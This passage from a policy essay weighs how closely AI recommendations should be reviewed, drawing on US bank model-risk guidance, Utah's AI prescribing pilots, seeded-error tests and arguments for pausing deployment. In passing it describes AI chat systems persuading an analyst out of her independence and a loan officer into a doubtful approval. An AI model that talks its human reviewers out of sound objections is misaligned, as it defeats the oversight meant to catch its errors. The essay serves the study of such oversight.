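| Named owner | Board appoints a director | £900 (6 hours) |
| Outside checks on five figures | First reviewer | £750 (5 hours) |
| Opposing case | Midwives at the smaller unit | £2,400 (16 hours) |
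| Second reviewer | Analyst who hasn't used the system | £3,300 (22 hours) |
| Protection for objectors | Senior managers | Some delayed decisions |
| Full record | Records office | £150 (1 hour) |
| Seeded-error tests | Internal auditors | Shared across the year's reviews |

The priced items cost about £7,700 in total. If a mistaken closure would do £1 million of harm, reducing the chance of one by 0.8 percentage points would cover that cost. That seems a modest reduction to aim for, given that one figure in the decision was off by 20 minutes.

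The same procedure would be far too expensive for routine work. If the second reviewer spent 22 hours on each of the 980 recommendations that the first reviewer had passed, she would prevent 12 errors at a cost of about £270,000 each. If each review took half an hour, the cost would fall to about £6,100 per error. Whether that is worth paying depends on what an average error costs, so the organisation has to sort its decisions by the cost of an error before choosing how to review them.

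### What US regulators ask of banks

Banks have used statistical models to make expensive decisions for decades, so their regulators have thought about who should question a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know enough to question the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get something changed. The hospital analyst had the expertise, at least about the road, but she lost her independence during the chat, and nothing suggests that she had much standing with the board.

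Under the guidance, banks should scrutinize a model more closely the more material it is, which depends on its purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. Banks should validate a supplier's model even if the supplier won't reveal its code. They should also consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. The same concern applies to two analysts who consult the same chatbot.

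The guidance is also useful for urgent decisions. A bank that has to use a model before validating it should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. A hospital that had to close a unit overnight because of a flood could likewise label the AI's advice as unchecked, make the closure temporary and finish the review within a fixed number of days.

But the guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's credit-risk model but not a chatbot that persuades a loan officer to approve a loan to a doubtful company. The guidance is also unenforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank simply for ignoring it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative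 AI.

The OCC's framework for examiners, published in November, covers some of what the April guidance left out. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework suggests that banks name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. It also distinguishes a person who must approve an output before anyone uses it from one who monitors the system and can intervene. It isn't binding on banks either. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, but the disclosure doesn't show whether that review was substantive.

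### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that starts with close review and then loosens it. The pilot allows an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the AI's decisions after it makes them, until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

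The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the system. The agreement runs for 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs, a protection few business software customers get.

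The number of patients in each stage limits what the state can learn. If physicians found no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none among 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians catch every serious error. If they caught only 40%, the rate could be as high as about 7% after 100 patients and 1.5% after 500. Before loosening review, a regulator should therefore measure what share of planted errors the physicians catch, as well as how often they agree with the AI.

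An earlier Utah pilot has been more controversial. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Accounts of the safeguards differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, describes physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%.

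In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

The state's figures so far are reassuring. Hooper Lundy reports that Doctronic compared the system's outputs with the decisions of supervising clinicians, and that no reported incident was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The comparison is weaker evidence if the clinicians saw the system's answers before making their own decisions, because some of their agreement may then be deference.

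Loosening review in stages makes sense when an organisation has many similar cases and soon finds out about its mistakes. A hospital group may close only one maternity unit in ten years, so it would never have enough cases to reach the second stage.

### Whether to pause instead

Relins and Birks would probably think these requirements come too late. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers know how it behaves in particular policing tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough. It could also suspend a system, and could require a new evaluation when the model changed. They want forces to prefer a narrow, purpose-built tool if one could do the job.

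They argue that a force finds it hard to stop using a system once it has built its work around it, because it has already spent the money, its staff depend on the system and its leaders have promised savings. This seems right. A hospital group that had already halved its planning office would be reluctant to run a test that might show it needed the planners back. At the least, organisations should run the persuasion and seeded-error tests before they use a system for critical decisions.

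Their other objection is that real review uses up the time AI was meant to save. The added time described above partly supports this, since a second reviewer alone would double the time the analyst had. For a closure or a takeover, though, a board might accept a slower process if it led to a better decision. The objection is stronger for routine paperwork, where saving time is usually the only reason to use AI.

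A full pause would make some of the evidence hard to collect. Relins and Birks themselves say that findings from one setting transfer poorly to another, and that each deployment has to produce its own evidence under operational conditions. A police force could run a system alongside its normal work without letting officers see the output. That would show how often the system was wrong, but not whether it could persuade an officer to drop a sound objection. Testing that would require officers to use the system on practice cases.

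### The case for lighter review

Review can also do harm by delaying or blocking good recommendations. Doctronic says in a Medical Economics article (2026) that a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States happen because patients don't take their medication. He has a product to sell, and people miss doses for many reasons besides a late renewal. But a regulator who counts only the AI's errors will overlook patients harmed while waiting for a doctor to approve a correct renewal.

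AI can also make the work more accurate, as it seems to have done at Greenfields, and people are often wrong to override it.

The seeded-error example shows how this can weaken the case for a second reviewer. She stops 12 of the 30 errors that reach her. If she also wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 sound recommendations, she blocks 19 good ones. Leaving aside her salary, she does more good than harm only if accepting a bad recommendation is at least 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. If she wrongly rejects 10%, she blocks 95, and the required ratio rises to about 8.

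For the maternity unit, a ratio of 8 seems plausible. Wrongly objecting to the closure might delay it by a month while the owner investigated, whereas a mistaken closure could injure someone and would be hard to reverse. For renewing blood pressure pills, delay may be the greater danger. The case for lighter review is therefore much stronger for renewals than for closures. Greenfields doesn't change this, because nothing in that trial suggests that checking a few important figures afterwards would have cancelled out the benefit of using the agent.

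The balance will also shift as systems improve. Suppose only five of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong. The first reviewer would let three through, and the second would stop about one of them while still blocking about 20 good recommendations. An organisation could then reasonably reserve second reviewers for decisions it can't undo. However, it would need seeded errors more, because its remaining reviewers would see too few real errors for anyone to tell whether they were still catching them.
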